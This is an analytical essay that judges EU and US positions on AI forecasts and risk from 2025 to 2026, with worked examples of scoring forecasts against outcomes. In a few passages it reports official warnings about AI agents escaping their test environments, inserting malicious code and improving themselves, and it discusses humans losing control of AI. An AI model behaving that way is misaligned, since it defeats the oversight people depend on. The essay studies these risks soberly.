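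The critics' demand for formal proof was strange, though, because nobody can formally prove when AI will reach a given ability, and the same standard would rule out saying confidently that it won't happen in 2026. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories also stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR's trend was empirical data and a good deal more than marketing, though it didn't establish that AI would reason like a person by 2026.

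### Judging the budget argument

Her conclusion about the budget doesn't depend on the forecast. A seven-year budget should leave room for surprises if AI might advance quickly or if nobody knows how quickly it will advance. The risk of floods and wars would justify leaving that room even without AI. An official who thought near-human reasoning had a 10 per cent chance by 2026 could have supported the same reform.

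Two months later the Commission proposed a budget for 2028 to 2034. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called it more flexible than its predecessors and put its size at €2 trillion. If the EU again held back less than 4 per cent for surprises, it would have under €80 billion for them over seven years. Holding back more makes it harder for regions and research programmes to plan, and elected members may have less say over how the money is spent. But the EU can still spend a reserve on something else if AI disappoints. Because the measure is easy to reverse, modest confidence in the forecast is enough to justify it, so the charge of excess fails on this point.

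The charge is more serious for measures that are hard to undo. Shrishak and Birhane point to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the country was not on course to meet its 2030 emissions target. If officials justified the expansion by expecting near-human reasoning in 2026, a mistaken forecast could waste money and electricity. But they also had other reasons, such as demand for cloud computing and a wish to depend less on American suppliers. A critic would have to show how much of the expansion the EU would have dropped under a more cautious forecast.

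### What AI could do by late 2026

In July 2025, two months after the speech and before the scientists published their letter, AI systems passed an important test by reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the summer of 2026 AI had proved dozens of theorems, and it has proved harder ones since. Several models had also matched superforecasters at predicting world events.

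On the easier reading, the forecast came true months early. In mathematics, AI has done much more than approach the reasoning of most people. The middle reading is harder to settle because AI's ability is still uneven. For example, the models that Wu and colleagues tested were poor at predicting scientific advances.

None of this improves the Commission's sourcing. Its change from "some" to "we" was poorly supported in May 2025, and the Olympiad result does not alter that. Crediting the Commission with good judgement because AI improved would mean judging the forecast by its outcome.

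The scientists, however, made two separate accusations. They called the forecast unscientific, which is a criticism of its method that later events can't settle. They also called it inaccurate, which later events can test. Read as a flat statement about whether AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, that part of the letter now looks mistaken.

A reviewer can also criticise the signatories' objection without hindsight. They wrote in November 2025, so they should be judged on the evidence available that month, which included the four-month-old Olympiad result. They gave that result too little weight by objecting to the date without acknowledging that it was defensible for some kinds of reasoning. They could have added that qualification and kept their complaint about sources.

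### The official positions of September 2026

Other official views can still be tested. In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen warned about hacking by AI, agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and models that improve themselves. She announced that the EU would bring the main AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier", meaning slow the development of the most advanced models. She didn't give a date or name the companies.

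*Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the phrase to Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he urged rival companies to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and seek an exemption from US competition law so that they could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

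Von der Leyen defended her position much as the Commission had defended the 2025 forecast. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The developers also disagreed with one another, as Zuckerberg had shown the day before.

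Still, the executives' word deserves more weight here than it did in 2025. A company that asks to slow down is arguing against its immediate interest in selling better models, so its warning is less likely to be marketing. Some skepticism is warranted, though, because a leading company may also gain if an agreed slowdown holds back its rivals. This time she also cited incidents, which investigators can check without trusting any executive.

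By contrast, Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported on 15 September that President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "hoax" and presented himself as the only safeguard the world needs. Some US officials and technology executives also argued that slowing down could give China an advantage, which is an objection to the measure rather than the forecast.

People inside the US government held other views. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey released on 2 September in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The survey shows that some officials hold this view, but judging how common it is would require knowing how many people the organisers asked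 and how they chose them.

### What a reviewer should write down now

These three positions sound like answers to one question, but each concerns a different event.

| Position | Event | What the reviewer needs to pin down |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen: pace the frontier | Serious harm from hacking, autonomous agents or self-improving models | A probability and a date; how much slower, and for how long |
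| Trump: a hoax | Human extinction caused by AI | A probability and a date; whether he also rejects lesser dangers |
| Dozens of US officials: at least 10% | Humans losing control of AI | A time limit, and what counts as losing control |

Von der Leyen and Trump could both turn out to be right, because extinction might be very unlikely while self-improving models still did enough damage to justify a slowdown. "Hoax" also implies that the people who spread the fear know it to be false. They could be sincere and mistaken, so the reviewer should record Trump's view of the danger separately from his view of their motives. If Trump meant that the chance of extinction is practically zero, he was more confident than the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent.

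The outcome alone will probably not settle much. Suppose one official puts the chance of loss of control by 2036 at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and the reviewer thinks each equally likely to be right. If humans are still in control in 2036, the first official had given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.9 per cent. The ratio is 0.90, so the reviewer's confidence in the first official should fall only from 50 to 47 per cent. Ten years without loss of control would feel like a victory for the second official but would be almost no evidence. Loss of control would be strong evidence for the first official, with a ratio of 100, but a review would be of little use by then.

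The two officials would do better to agree on earlier tests. For example, each might estimate the chance that outside evaluators will report, by the end of 2027, that a leading model left its test environment without being instructed to. If the worried official says 60 per cent and the relaxed one says 20, a report would raise a reviewer's confidence in the worried official from 50 to 75 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to 33. The officials would have to define the incident precisely, agree on who decides whether it happened, and allow for evaluators who lack access, since they could not report an incident even if one occurred.

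The record should also cover the measures. Calling a meeting takes very little money or effort, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies von der Leyen's announcement. A binding slowdown would need a separate entry covering its likely downsides, the share of the harm it would prevent, how easily governments could lift it, and what would happen if Chinese companies did not take part. The record should assess Trump's position the same way, because declining to act also has downsides. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no credible plan for a system that could not be shown to remain under human control. A reviewer could check a year later whether it has one.

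A slowdown may also affect whether serious harm occurs. If the reviewer thinks the chance of that harm is 10 per cent without a slowdown and 6 per cent with one, both figures belong in the record now. Otherwise, if a decade passes without serious harm after a slowdown, its supporters will take that as proof that it worked and its opponents as proof that it was unnecessary.

Finally, the reviewer can write down in advance how they will reach a verdict and leave a dated copy with someone from each side. It might read: "In 2036, I will not fault von der Leyen solely because AI has caused no disaster, or Trump solely because it has. I will ask whether the evidence publicly available in September 2026 put the danger above the threshold for the measures she proposed and he rejected. My estimate today is 5 per cent."
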